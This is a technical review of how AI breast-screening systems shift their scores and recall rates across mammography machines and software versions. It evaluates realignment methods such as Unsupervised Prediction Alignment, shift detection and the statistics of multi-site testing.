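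The live run was too small and too short to distinguish these possibilities with much confidence. The researchers followed the women for three months, during which the system's sensitivity was higher than the first reader's. But at the usual English detection rate, screening 9,266 women would find only about 80 cancers, so a sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of almost seven percentage points. Three months is also too short for most interval cancers to appear, so if the system flagged a woman whose cancer emerged a year later, the researchers would have counted that as a false alarm.

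### Why the five-service test gave no warning

The registry lists the same 11 London locations for both parts of the project, so the live run almost certainly took place at services that the retrospective test had already covered, but several years later. Adding 2016 data from a sixth or a tenth service would have done little to prepare the system for changes over those years.

Researchers studying interval and next-round cancers have to use old images, because those cancers take time to appear. With 39 months of follow-up, a test that finished before the live run could have used images no newer than August 2020. Warren and colleagues chose women screened in 2016, partly so that follow-up would be complete before the pandemic disrupted screening. Images this old may come from machines that the centre no longer owns.

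Setting a separate threshold for each service also hid any differences in scores between services, as separate thresholds for each manufacturer would have in the seven-site study of Mia. The retrospective test therefore supports Google's calibration procedure, provided that the calibration images resemble the ones the system will read. It doesn't show that a threshold set at one service will work at another, or at the same one after the equipment changes. The thresholds would be more informative about this than the sensitivities, because a wide spread between services would suggest that the system scores their images differently.

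As in the study of Mia, the number of women could not make up for this, because the 115,973 examinations gave a precise estimate only for images from 2015 and 2016.

### What hiding the results prevented

If the system had been the second reader, the first effect would have been extra work. At the first London service, AI had increased the arbitration rate to 9.4% even with a threshold set on local cases. Doubling the number of women it flagged would have raised that rate to around 15%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, as Warren and colleagues assume, the saving in reading time would have fallen from about a third to about a fifth.

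Some healthy women would probably have been called back as well. In the companion study, the arbitration panels upheld 26% of the AI system's false alarms, including some that the first reader had also flagged. Panels facing twice as many false alarms might also dismiss correct ones more readily. They had already overruled the system on 93 women who had cancer, and the original readers had also missed most of these cancers.

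In the silent run, the researchers could change the threshold repeatedly without any of these effects, and if they chose a bad value, they only had to adjust it again. The two human readers carried on as usual, so the researchers could also compare the AI's recall rate with the readers' rate for the same women.

With the same arrangement, the researchers would have detected a fall in scores, which is harder to notice in routine use. They would have seen a recall rate below the target and could have lowered the threshold before anyone relied on the system.

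## Realigning scores without cancer diagnoses

The London researchers used the recall rate to reset their thresholds, so they did not have to wait for diagnoses. A biopsy result can take weeks, and confirming that a woman was healthy takes until her next screen, three years later in the UK. But a recall rate can be used to check only one point on the score scale. An AI system may need two thresholds, as Mia did in the GEMINI simulations, and a new threshold does not correct misleading scores like those ProFound gave Philips examinations in Switzerland.

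Roschewitz and colleagues designed Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA), a method that corrects the whole scale at once. It is "unsupervised" because it uses no diagnoses from the new machine.

### Matching percentiles

UPA needs the AI system's scores for two groups of examinations. The reference set comes from a machine on which the threshold is known to work, and the alignment set comes from the new machine. The method has three steps:

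1. For each set, calculate the cumulative distribution F(*s*), the share of scores at or below *s*.
2. Fit a curve of straight segments that links each score on the new machine to the reference score at the same percentile.
3. Convert every later score from the new machine with this curve, then apply the original threshold.

In symbols, a score *s* becomes

*s*_aligned = F_reference⁻¹(F_new(*s*))

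Pan and colleagues used the same calculation to match the brightness of images. Here it adjusts the scores and leaves the images unchanged.

Blum and colleagues published enough of the Swiss score distributions for a reader to try this by hand, using Siemens as the reference and Philips as the new machine.

| Percentile | Siemens score | Philips score |
|---|---|---|
| 25th | 4 | 2 |
| 50th | 10 | 3 |
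| 75th | 21 | 6 |

A Philips score of 3 becomes 10, and a score of 6 becomes 21. A score of 4 is a third of the way from 3 to 6, so it becomes about 14, a third of the way from 10 to 21. A real curve would use many more points.

The threshold lies higher up the scale. On Siemens machines, a threshold of 37 flagged 12.9% of women, so after alignment it would also flag about 12.9% on Philips machines. The best threshold for Philips images alone flagged 8.4% and caught 25 of the 33 screen-detected cancers. Alignment would act like a lower threshold, catching at least those 25 cancers and flagging about 260 more women. ProFound's whole-number scores limit how finely the scores could be aligned. A quarter of the Philips examinations scored exactly 3, and all of these would have to get the same new score.

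Alignment keeps the women in the same order, so the AUC stays the same, but each score again means what it did on the reference machine. Roschewitz and colleagues checked this with the expected calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the actual frequency of cancer. It was 0.13 on the reference machine, 0.29 on a new machine and 0.14 after alignment. The method cannot make scores more accurate than they were on the reference machine, and a gap of 0.13 is large when fewer than 3% of the images show a breast with cancer.

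### Tests on three other manufacturers' images

The team tested UPA on their own network rather than on Mia. They trained the network on 12,285 cases from OPTIMAM and set its threshold on 3,221 cases from Hologic machines, at the point where sensitivity equals specificity. Then they applied the network at that threshold to about 4,000 cases from each of three other manufacturers. They repeated the test 500 times, each time drawing 1,000 cases to fit the curve and 2,500 different ones to measure the result.

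| New machine | Country | Youden index before | Youden index after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Before alignment, sensitivity and specificity on the Giotto images added up to only 1.295, so at least one was below 65%. After alignment, both were about 83%.

The index hardly changed on Siemens and GE images, although alignment largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity there too. Because the index is a sum, a gain in one cancels an equal loss in the other. A system with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity has an index of 0.60, and so does one with 80% of each. In a screening programme, the first would miss half as many cancers as the second but raise 50% more false alarms. The same pattern appeared with tissue slides from two hospitals that were new to the model.

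As in the seven-site study of Mia, all the Giotto images came from Hungary and all the others from the UK, so the large shift may not be due to the machine alone. The results are also for single images, whereas a screening programme makes decisions about each woman.

As few as 250 new cases restored the balance for every manufacturer, and results were close to their best with 500. Roschewitz and colleagues expect many sites to collect 500 cases within days. But UPA fits a separate curve for each machine. Aberdeen's five machines averaged about 310 examinations a month each, so collecting 500 cases on one machine would have taken about seven weeks.

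Setting a stricter threshold may also require more cases. The experiment's threshold flagged nearly a fifth of the images. If a centre wants to flag 5% of women, only 12 or 13 of 250 will lie above the threshold, and the true share flagged could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

The team also simulated a software update by feeding the network 250 Hologic cases a week and, from a certain week on, sharpening every image. Each week UPA refitted its curve to the previous two weeks of scores, and it soon restored the balance that the sharpening had upset. The correction could not be immediate, because the curve was based entirely on unsharpened images in the first week after the update and half on them in the second. A centre that knew the date of an update could hold back the AI results until it had enough new images. Aberdeen's real upgrade combined several changes, so sharpening alone may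 be an easier test.

In two further simulations, a new machine gradually replaced an old one or joined it. The balance held in both because each machine had its own curve.

Some of the researchers worked for Kheiron, which makes Mia, and several of them had also worked on the seven-site study. A company that sells an AI reader benefits from evidence that score shifts are easy to fix. A congress poster by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) still lists one of the team, Ben Glocker of Imperial College London, as a Kheiron employee. However, the team published its code and the network's scores, so others can check the calculations.

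### When more women really do have cancer

UPA treats every change in the distribution of scores as an error. It therefore works only if the new machine and the reference machine image similar women, with about the same proportion of cancers.

Cancer rates can change for ordinary reasons. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes how the proportion of screened people with cancer rose sharply when programmes restarted after the pandemic. In the made-up example from the start of this report, the system recalls 5% of healthy women and catches 80% of cancers, and 90 of every 10,000 women have cancer. To see what UPA would do with a similar rise, suppose that more women have cancer while the machine and its images stay the same.

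| Women with cancer, of 10,000 | Recalled, no alignment | Recalled, with alignment | Cancers caught, no alignment | Cancers caught, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 568 | 568 | 72 | 72 |
| 180 | 636 | 568 | 145 | 141 |
| 1,000 | 1,254 | 568 | 804 | 508 |

If the number of cancers doubles, the recall rate should rise from 5.7% to 6.4%. UPA keeps it at 5.7% by lowering the scores, so four more women with cancer fall below the threshold. The loss is small because more than 98% of the women are still healthy, and their scores make up nearly all of the distribution. But the aligned scores would not show that cancer had become twice as common.

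The last row could represent a clinic for women with symptoms. If such a clinic used a reference set from screening, UPA would make the system miss almost half of the cancers instead of a fifth.

If a centre knows the new cancer rate, it can resample the reference set to match, as Roschewitz and colleagues suggest. But it normally needs diagnoses to learn that rate.

Age and breast density can cause the same problem. All three AI systems in the Swedish study did worse on women in their forties. If a machine starts to image more of these women, the scores may differ because their breasts differ, and alignment would correct the scores as if the machine had caused the difference.

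*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Gao, Kwon and Ramirez, 2026) tested UPA independently on microscope images of breast cancer. The networks classified cells as dividing or lookalikes on slides from a scanner whose images were not used in training. The table shows one network's F1 score, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of flagged cells that are dividing. A perfect score is 1.

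| Share of cells that were dividing | No correction | UPA | Larger model as reference | Threshold chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% to 43% (as collected) | 0.725 | 0.760 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 20% | 0.609 | 0.566 | 0.646 | 0.666 |
| 60% | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.842 |

With the original mix of cells, which was close to the mix in the reference set, UPA did almost as well as a threshold chosen using the correct answers. When the researchers changed the mix, UPA did worse than no correction. The same happened with a second network. In breast screening the damage should be much smaller, because even doubling the cancer rate would change the mix by only about one woman in a hundred.

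The fourth column shows another way of correcting scores without labels. The researchers had trained the small network to imitate a much larger one. On the new scanner, they shifted all the small network's scores by the same amount to match the larger network's scores for the same cells as closely as possible. This still worked when the mix changed, because the comparison no longer depended on the old mix. It requires a larger model that works well on the new scanner. One of the four larger models they tried had a badly placed threshold, and the correction passed that error on to the small network.

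### When the ranking has got worse

Alignment cannot repair a loss of discrimination. In the earlier example of a machine that blurs cancers, the number caught falls from 72 to 40 of 90 while healthy women's scores stay the same. UPA would return the share of women recalled to 5.7%, from 5.4%, but would catch only one more cancer.

Roschewitz and colleagues state this limit, and their network's AUC remained stable on images from all three new manufacturers. Other systems have been less stable, including the three that Schurz and colleagues tested on Philips and GE images. The losses can be much larger for research models. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, a comparison across four countries, reports that AUC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 when models were applied to a new dataset.

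The centre would find it hard to tell which situation it was in, because UPA can make the distribution of scores look right in every case. Only diagnoses show whether the women with high scores are still the ones with cancer.

### Working out what changed

Before aligning the scores, a centre needs to know whether the change is in the images or in the women being screened. Roschewitz, Mehta, Jones and Glocker tried to automate this check in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. Their method compares recent examinations with a reference set in two ways.

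For the AI system's outputs, it measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For the images, it uses a neural network trained without labels to turn each one into a list of numbers that describe its appearance. It then calculates

difference = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the recent set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

The result is close to zero if both sets contain the same kinds of image. The method then works through these steps:

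1. If neither comparison finds a significant difference, report no shift.
2. Otherwise, use the AI outputs to estimate how common each diagnosis is in the recent set, and resample the reference set to match.
3. Compare the images again. If the difference has gone, report prevalence shift.
4. If the images still differ, look at the outputs. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, report that both the prevalence and the images have changed. Otherwise, report a change in the images alone.

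In the mammography test, with 250 recent examinations, comparing the outputs detected only 25% of the acquisition shifts, while comparing the images detected at least 80% with any trained network. The full method correctly identified the cause more than 80% of the time for every simulated acquisition shift, and 79% of the time when prevalence also changed.

These results are of limited use for cancer screening because the AI model tested classified breast density. Every examination falls into one of four density categories, so 250 examinations give a fair estimate of how common each category is. But 250 screening examinations would include only about two cancers. If the cancer rate doubled, there would be four or five, and that increase could easily be due to chance. The study therefore does not show that the method could detect the kind of rise in cancer rate that UPA would hide.

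The second step also has a weakness, because estimating prevalence from the outputs requires assuming that each diagnosis still produces the same range of scores, which may not hold on a new machine. Gao and colleagues showed this problem with three other estimators of the same general type. On one scanner, 35% of the cells were dividing, but the network labelled only 21% as dividing because its scores had dropped. The estimators treated the lower scores as evidence of fewer dividing cells and made the error larger, putting the share at between 4% and 9%.

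A reviewer raised a similar objection when the Imperial team submitted *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* to a 2025 conference. The reviewer argued that, without labels, it is difficult to tell a real change in prevalence from a model that performs poorly on new data. The team replied in the published reviews that this was why they compared images as well as outputs, and the reviewer then recommended acceptance. Another reviewer pointed out that the team had not tested whether identifying the cause led to a better correction.

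Knowing that the images have changed does not identify the cause, because screening older women and installing a new detector both change them. The file header can often show the cause. In Aberdeen, the software version recorded in the header explained the jumps in recall without any analysis of the images.

A change in the images also doesn't mean that the AI system is doing worse. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* found that a model could identify a mammogram's source dataset almost perfectly, even after the researchers had standardised the brightness. Gao and colleagues could identify the slide scanner just as easily from the internal features of their most robust models. A sensitive image test may therefore flag almost any new machine, including one that leaves the scores unchanged. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest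 X-rays, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) treat whether the images have changed and whether the AI system is doing worse as separate questions.

False alarms add to the work. In most of the Imperial tests, the method reported a shift about 5% of the time when there was none, and the rate was somewhat higher for mammography. At 5%, a centre that checked six machines every week would have about 16 false alarms a year.

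Small samples also make real shifts easy to miss. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tried to detect a growing proportion of men among patients having chest X-rays. With 4,000 images, their test detected a 40% increase, but with 500 it never gave a significant result. The test also detected the arrival of COVID-19, after a delay, while the AUC barely changed.

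Monitoring each site separately seems to help detect shifts. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) compared several ways of monitoring an AI system that predicts how well breast cancer will respond to treatment. In a simulated network of hospitals, every scheme that monitored sites individually detected shifts better than one that pooled their results, by 1.4% to 10.3% on the F1 score. This fits what happened in Aberdeen, where the effect of the upgrade was clearest in each machine's monthly figures.

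### A device that changes its own scores

If UPA ran continuously, a woman's result would depend partly on who else had been screened on the same machine in the previous fortnight. An image that scored just above the threshold one week could score just below it the next. Regulators approve medical devices based on evidence of their performance, and that evidence is harder to interpret if a device keeps adjusting its output.

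Roschewitz and colleagues accept that a manufacturer would have to agree the procedure with regulators in advance, and that centres would still need regular audits against human readers. They suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that someone can check whether the mix of women being screened has changed. Rotalinti and colleagues, an expert group that was convened by the UK regulator and also includes Glocker, favour plans that specify beforehand which changes are permitted and how to test and reverse them. A plan for UPA would need to specify when the correction must stop, for example when a machine moves from screening to a clinic for women with symptoms.

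## What multi-site evaluation can and cannot reveal

Realigning scores only helps a centre that knows its scores have shifted. In each failure described so far, the AI system had already performed well on other images, or its developer had reason to expect that it would. The table compares that earlier evidence with the failure that followed.

| Case | Earlier evidence | What failed | What exposed it | Did a new threshold repair it? |
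|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density model trained on Hologic images | AUC of 0.98 on other women's Hologic images | AUC of 0.56 on GE images | A test on a manufacturer absent from training | No |
| Mia in Aberdeen | 275,900 examinations at seven sites | Recall rate of 48.3%, with jumps after software upgrades | Monthly recall rates for each machine | Mostly, with one threshold per software version |
| Three AI systems in Sweden | Calibration on another manufacturer's images | Up to 33% fewer cancers found, or up to 442% more false positives | A deliberate mismatch | Partly: GE images still gave more false positives |
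| ProFound in Switzerland | Training images from over 100 sites, and a licence for all three machines | 12 of 33 screen-detected cancers missed on Philips machines | Results split by machine | Partly: it still missed 8 of 33 |
| Google's system in London | 115,973 examinations at five services | Live recall rates of 11.3% and 12.3% | Two weeks of a silent run | Partly: the rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0% |

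The London rates come from Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The first human readers recalled 3.8% of women at one service and 5.3% at the other during the same two weeks, so the AI system was recalling far too many at both. Yet its AUC for single breasts was 0.98 in the live run, the same as in the retrospective test. Similarly, Mia had an AUC of 0.95 in Aberdeen while recalling almost half of the women. The AUC alone would not have revealed the excess recalls in either place.

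### A warning inside the five-service test

The retrospective test of Google's system showed signs of a problem, but not in its headline results. Kelly and colleagues found essentially the same performance on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines. But splitting the Hologic examinations by model showed that the system recalled 6.3% of women imaged on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions. The newer model accounted for only 4,692 of the 115,973 examinations, so its higher recall rate raised the overall rate by just 0.2 percentage points.

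Mia's scores had also differed between the same two machine models. Kheiron had calibrated it on the Lorad Selenia, and it gave much higher scores to images from Aberdeen's Selenia Dimensions machines. The 10.9% is also close to the live rates in London. If the two London services had switched to the newer machines by 2023, which would fit the news reports of new equipment, the retrospective data could have predicted the excess. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the women imaged on the two machine models may have differed as well.

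### Why Philips images did well in Sweden and badly in Switzerland

All three AI systems in the Swedish study had a higher AUC on Philips images than on GE images. In Switzerland, ProFound did much worse on Philips machines than on the other two. Both countries' data include the same Philips model, the L50, so Philips images are probably not simply easy or hard for AI.

The clearest evidence comes from within the Swedish study. At a shared threshold, AI-1 flagged more of the healthy examinations on Philips machines than on GE machines, while AI-2 flagged fewer. Both systems read the same examinations, so only a difference between the systems can explain why the effects went in opposite directions.

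That difference most likely comes from training. Blum and colleagues suspect that ProFound's training data included too few Philips images. The systems in Sweden may have been trained on more of them, but this is a guess.

The contrast between the countries is also smaller than it looks. The Swedish cancers on GE machines were probably harder to find, and the Swedish study compared Philips only with GE. A Norwegian study, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), includes four manufacturers. It tested version 2.8 of Vara, one of the three products in the Swedish study, and counted both screen-detected and interval cancers.

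| Machine | Examinations | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens Inspiration | 599,358 | 0.927 (0.923–0.932) |
| Hologic Selenia Dimensions | 237,105 | 0.921 (0.914–0.929) |
| Philips L50 | 71,087 | 0.900 (0.884–0.916) |
| GE SenoClaire | 109,658 | 0.895 (0.882–0.907) |

Vara ranked women about equally well on Philips and GE images, and somewhat better on Siemens and Hologic images. How well an AI system seems to do on Philips images therefore depends partly on which other manufacturers a study includes.

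A failure like the Swiss one arises from a particular pairing of AI system and machine, so a list of safe machines or of robust AI systems would not prevent it. The UK survey found 36 combinations of machine model and software version, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found evaluations of 11 commercial AI systems. That makes almost 400 possible pairings, before counting processing settings or updates to the AI systems.

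### Studies in which performance held steady

Most published evaluations, including some large ones, report nothing as dramatic as the cases in the table. In the Norwegian study, which covers ten centres and 18 years of screening, Vara's AUC ranged from 0.896 at the worst centre to 0.937 at the best.

The differences could still matter to patients. If scores are normally distributed and an AI system flags 10% of healthy women, a system with an AUC of 0.927 would catch about 78% of cancers, and one with an AUC of 0.895 would catch about 69%. The machines may not explain all of that gap. For example, one centre supplied all the Philips images, so its working practices or patients could have lowered the AUC.

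The Norwegian study provides less evidence about thresholds. Hovda's team ranked all the examinations together by score. The top 3% contained 81.5% of the screen-detected cancers, and the top 10% contained 92.8%. The team reports the AUC for each manufacturer, but not how many of each manufacturer's examinations were in the top 3%. If Vara gave low scores to one manufacturer's images, as ProFound did, examinations from its machines would rarely rank in the top 3%, and the overall figures would hardly show it.

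An earlier German study did test whether a threshold works at new sites. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) developed an AI system for Vara on images from six screening sites and tested it on images from those sites and two others. They used a separate set of images from the first six sites to choose a threshold at which the system matched the radiologists' sensitivity.

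| | Six original sites | Two new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers in the test | 1,670 | 2,793 |
| AUC | 0.944 | 0.951 |
| Sensitivity | 84.2% | 84.6% |
| Healthy women flagged | 10.5% | 8.7% |

This is good evidence that a threshold can transfer to a new site, but the test included no new manufacturers. The test images came from Siemens, Hologic and Fujifilm machines, and so did some of the training images. Machines from other manufacturers took 12.3% of the images in the collection, which the team used for training but not for testing.

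Leibig and colleagues also report consistent sensitivity across eight sites and three manufacturers, but that result is for AI and radiologists together. The AI decides the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Working alone, it did not match the radiologists' sensitivity at every site and on every manufacturer's machines. The radiologists may therefore have made up for some of its weaknesses, much as the human readers in the simulated double reading with Mia would have made up for a bad threshold.

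Comparing two manufacturers within one institution makes it less likely that the groups of women being compared differ. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* (Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2023) tested Transpara 1.6.0 on 17,777 screening examinations from a European institution that used both Siemens and Hologic machines. The two groups of women were almost the same age and had the same median breast thickness. Transpara's AUC was 0.93 on Siemens images and 0.92 on Hologic images, and the researchers concluded that its diagnostic ability did not depend on the machine.

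Their results at a fixed threshold support that conclusion less well. When the team counted only the top score of 10 as positive, Transpara flagged 13.6% of women without a cancer diagnosis on Siemens machines and 10.3% on Hologic machines. With more than 17,000 such women, chance is not a plausible explanation. ScreenPoint calibrates Transpara to give each score from 1 to 10 to about 10% of normal examinations, so it gave about a third more top scores than intended on Siemens machines.

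Sensitivity was 90.1% on Siemens machines and 81.8% on Hologic machines. Only 33 cancers were imaged on Hologic machines, so the gap of eight percentage points has a margin of error of about 15 points and may be due to chance. The AUC comparison is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that includes differences of up to 0.07.

Some of the study's significance tests also look wrong. On Hologic machines, the AUC was 0.85 for lower-dose examinations and 0.96 for higher-dose ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.003 to 0.23, which excludes zero, but the paper gives a p-value of 0.476 and calls the difference non-significant. Riveira-Martin and colleagues point out that there were few cancers at low doses, so the difference may not be real. Still, the study is hardly evidence that dose has no effect.

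A much larger comparison of Siemens and Hologic appeared in August 2026. Marthe Larsen and colleagues ran Transpara 2.1 on 100,000 examinations from each manufacturer's machines at eight Norwegian centres, according to AuntMinnieEurope. The data include 1,603 cancers. If these were split evenly between the two manufacturers, a sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points for each, compared with about 14 for the Hologic images in the smaller study.

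However, AuntMinnieEurope and DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts* report results by manufacturer only for breast density. Median density was 7.8% on Hologic and 6.7% on Siemens. The software put a woman's left and right breasts in different density categories in 16.7% of Hologic examinations and 20.2% of Siemens ones. Both accounts combine the two manufacturers in their cancer detection figures, so they do not show whether Transpara worked equally well on each.

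Differences between the women screened can have a large effect on a comparison between sites. The AUC fell from 0.955 in the least dense breasts to 0.857 in the densest, a much larger difference than the Norwegian study of Vara found between manufacturers. A site that screens more women with dense breasts could therefore look worse than another even if both used identical machines.

AI has also performed well in live use at many sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites, where radiologists could choose whether to use an AI system. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 3.7% of women; without it, they found 5.7 per 1,000 and recalled 3.8%. A serious fault at most of the sites would probably have reduced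 the benefit or raised the recall rate. But these figures are averages across the sites, and radiologists made the final decisions, so a poor threshold at one site could easily have gone unnoticed.

### How much results vary between studies

The 2026 meta-analysis combined the AUCs of AI systems from 14 studies, with 1.2 million examinations and 9,392 cancers. The average was 0.890, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.858 to 0.915. That interval describes the uncertainty of the average. A programme thinking of buying an AI system needs to know what to expect in a new place, which is a wider range:

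expected range = average ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true results across studies, SE is the standard error of the average, and *t* is a multiplier slightly above 2. More data make SE smaller but leave τ unchanged. The meta-analysis calculated this range on a transformed scale that keeps the AUC below 1, and obtained 0.731 to 0.960.

A rough version of the same calculation for the ten Norwegian centres gives a range of 0.89 to 0.95, so one AI system in one programme varied much less than different systems in different countries. Both ranges are useful, but a programme that has already chosen a product should not treat the wider one as a forecast for it.

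Much of the wider spread probably comes from differences in which women the studies include and how long they wait for missed cancers to appear, rather than from machines. In Schurz and colleagues' Swedish data, the radiologists' measured sensitivity was 93% with one year of follow-up, 73% with two, 54% with three and 33% with four, although the readings were the same. The meta-analysis accepted any study with at least one year of follow-up.

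The review also tested possible explanations for the spread in results. Neither the year of publication nor the use of extra cancer cases accounted for it, but region explained more of it. The European studies had an average AUC of 0.928 and agreed closely, while those from outside Europe and North America averaged 0.840. However, only four studies were European, and the regions also differed in their AI systems and reading practices, so the review treats the regional explanation as a hypothesis.

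Sensitivity and specificity also varied a great deal. Across nine studies, the summary specificity was 92.4%. One standard deviation either side of that runs from about 83% to 97%, so the share of healthy women flagged would vary from about 3% to 17%. Part of this variation arose because the studies chose their thresholds differently. Three matched a human reader's specificity, two chose the best threshold on the test data, and four used a preset value. Two studies using the same AI system and the same machines could therefore differ in recall because they chose the threshold differently.

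The review argues that a programme buys a specific version of an AI system, calibrated for specific hardware, and that both will change during the contract. It found that 21 of its 26 studies named the AI system and its version. Results for an older version are weaker evidence about a newer one, and an update to the mammography machines can make those results out of date even if the AI system has not changed.

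### The chance of meeting a failure

Suppose that an AI system fails on a fraction *f* of configurations, where a configuration means a machine model with its software version and settings. If a study tests *n* sites and each is an independent random draw, the chance that it misses every failing configuration is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the AI fails at 10% of sites (*f* = 10%), the chance that a seven-site test includes no failing site is 0.9⁷ = 0.48. A developer who tests at seven sites and finds no problem therefore had only about an even chance of finding one. For a 95% chance of including at least one failing site, the developer would need to test at 29 sites.

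If a study finds no failures, the same formula gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably possible, which is the value of *f* for which (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Sites tested | Chance of missing all failures, if 10% of configurations fail | Highest failure rate compatible with finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 7 | 48% | 35% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 12 | 28% | 22% |
| 29 | 5% | 10% |

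Nobody knows the true failure rate, and 10% is only an example. The calculation also assumes that the study would detect a failure at any included site that had one, which requires checking the AI system's own recall rate and sensitivity at each site.

The number of women does not appear in the formula, so testing more women at the same sites leaves the chance unchanged.

### Why real sites are not random draws

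The sites in these studies are less varied than a random sample would be. Four of the seven sites in the Mia study belonged to one Hungarian centre and supplied images from one manufacturer. Counting those four as a single draw reduces the sample from seven to four and raises the chance of missing every failure from 48% to 66%. Centres in one programme also tend to buy the same equipment and install the same updates.

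Centres that take part in research need digital archives, staff who can extract the images, and links to cancer registries. They may maintain their machines better than the average centre, or have newer ones. The developer may also have trained the AI system on images from similar centres.

Exclusions make the sample even more uniform. The German study left the less common manufacturers out of its tests, and the Swiss study left out a site whose machine was incompatible with ProFound. The Norwegian study included only examinations with exactly four images because Vara could not process any others. Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they remove some of the images most likely to cause failures.

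A study could find more failures by choosing centres that cover as many combinations of machine model and software version as possible than by sampling the same number of centres at random. Centres with common machines would dominate a random sample, and a rare model might not appear at all. However, the chosen centres would give a poor estimate of average performance unless the team weighted each combination by how many women it serves.

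Even a perfect sample covers only the configurations that exist when the study collects its images. Suppose a service has five machines, each gets a new software version every two years, and 10% of new versions cause a failure. If all five machines get the same version, the service tries five new configurations in ten years and has a 41% chance of at least one failure. If each machine's update carried an independent risk, there would be 25 new configurations and the chance would be 93%. The real figure would probably be closer to 41%, but either is too high for a programme to rely on a test it did before the first update.

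### How many examinations each site needs

A study that includes a failing configuration also needs enough women screened with it to detect the failure. How many depends on the type of failure. In the example of a half-point rise in scores, the share of healthy women recalled went from 5% to 12.6%. Among 200 women, the AI system would recall on average about 10 before the shift and 25 after it. If a centre treated 17 or more recalls as a warning, it would catch the shift about 97% of the time and raise a false alarm about 2% of the time.

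Detecting a fall in scores takes slightly more data, because there are fewer recalls to count. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the recall rate from 5% to 1.6% requires about 250 examinations.

Sensitivity is much harder to check, since only women with cancer contribute to it. The same downward shift cut sensitivity from 80% to 64%. The number of cancers needed to tell these apart is

*n* = [1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

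where *p*₀ is 0.80 and *p*₁ is 0.64. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. The answer is about 55 cancers. With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that means screening some 9,000 women. At the rate of about 310 examinations a month on each of Aberdeen's machines, one machine would take two and a half years to reach that number.

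This assumes the usual sensitivity of 80% is already known. A study that has to measure sensitivity on two machines and compare the results needs about 120 cancers, or 20,000 examinations, per machine.

Few comparisons in this field are that large. The Swiss study had 20 to 62 screen-detected cancers per machine model. When a study this small reports no significant difference in sensitivity between machines, it may have had little chance of finding one. Collecting cancers over several years, as the Swedish study did, gives a larger number but risks mixing old and new equipment.

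A test with a few hundred examinations per machine can therefore reveal a large shift in the recall rate, but not a decline in the AI's ability to distinguish examinations with cancer from those without if the recall rate stays the same. In the earlier example of a machine that blurred cancers, the recall rate hardly changed, so counting any practical number of recalls would not have revealed the problem quickly.

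### How pooled results hide one machine

Suppose ten equally busy sites test the same AI system, and its scores fall by half a point at one of them. Sensitivity drops from 80% to 64% at that site, but pooled sensitivity drops only to 78.4%. Even with 500 cancers in total, the pooled figure has a margin of error of almost four percentage points, so the drop would be hard to detect. If scores at one site rise instead, the share of healthy women flagged there increases from 5% to 12.6%, but the pooled share reaches only 5.8%.

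In the Swiss study, ProFound with the common threshold found 4.81 cancers per 1,000 women across all machines, compared with 5.07 for the radiologists, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.33). On Philips machines alone, ProFound found 3.99 per 1,000 and the radiologists found 5.73. The pooled result alone would have suggested that the common threshold was acceptable.

The AUC hides a shift in scores even more effectively. A separate AUC for each machine stays the same if all its scores move together. A pooled AUC does fall slightly, because some of the comparisons are then between a woman with cancer on one machine and a healthy woman on the other. In the made-up example, suppose that half of all women are screened on a machine that adds 0.5 to every score. In half of the comparisons, both women come from the same machine and the difference between their scores averages 2.5, as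 before. In a quarter it averages 3, and in the remaining quarter it averages 2. The pooled AUC is then

½ Φ(2.5/√2) + ¼ Φ(3/√2) + ¼ Φ(2/√2) = 0.957

Without the shift, the AUC would be 0.961. The shift changes the AUC by 0.004, even though the AI system recalls two and a half times as many healthy women on half of the machines.

Evaluations should therefore report results for each machine model and software version. The most useful figures are the number of examinations and cancers, the share of women flagged, the sensitivity, the AUC, and the number of examinations the AI system could not read. This takes little extra work, because the image headers usually record both the model and the software version. Kelly's team found the difference between two Hologic models this way, whereas a breakdown by manufacturer had shown nothing unusual.

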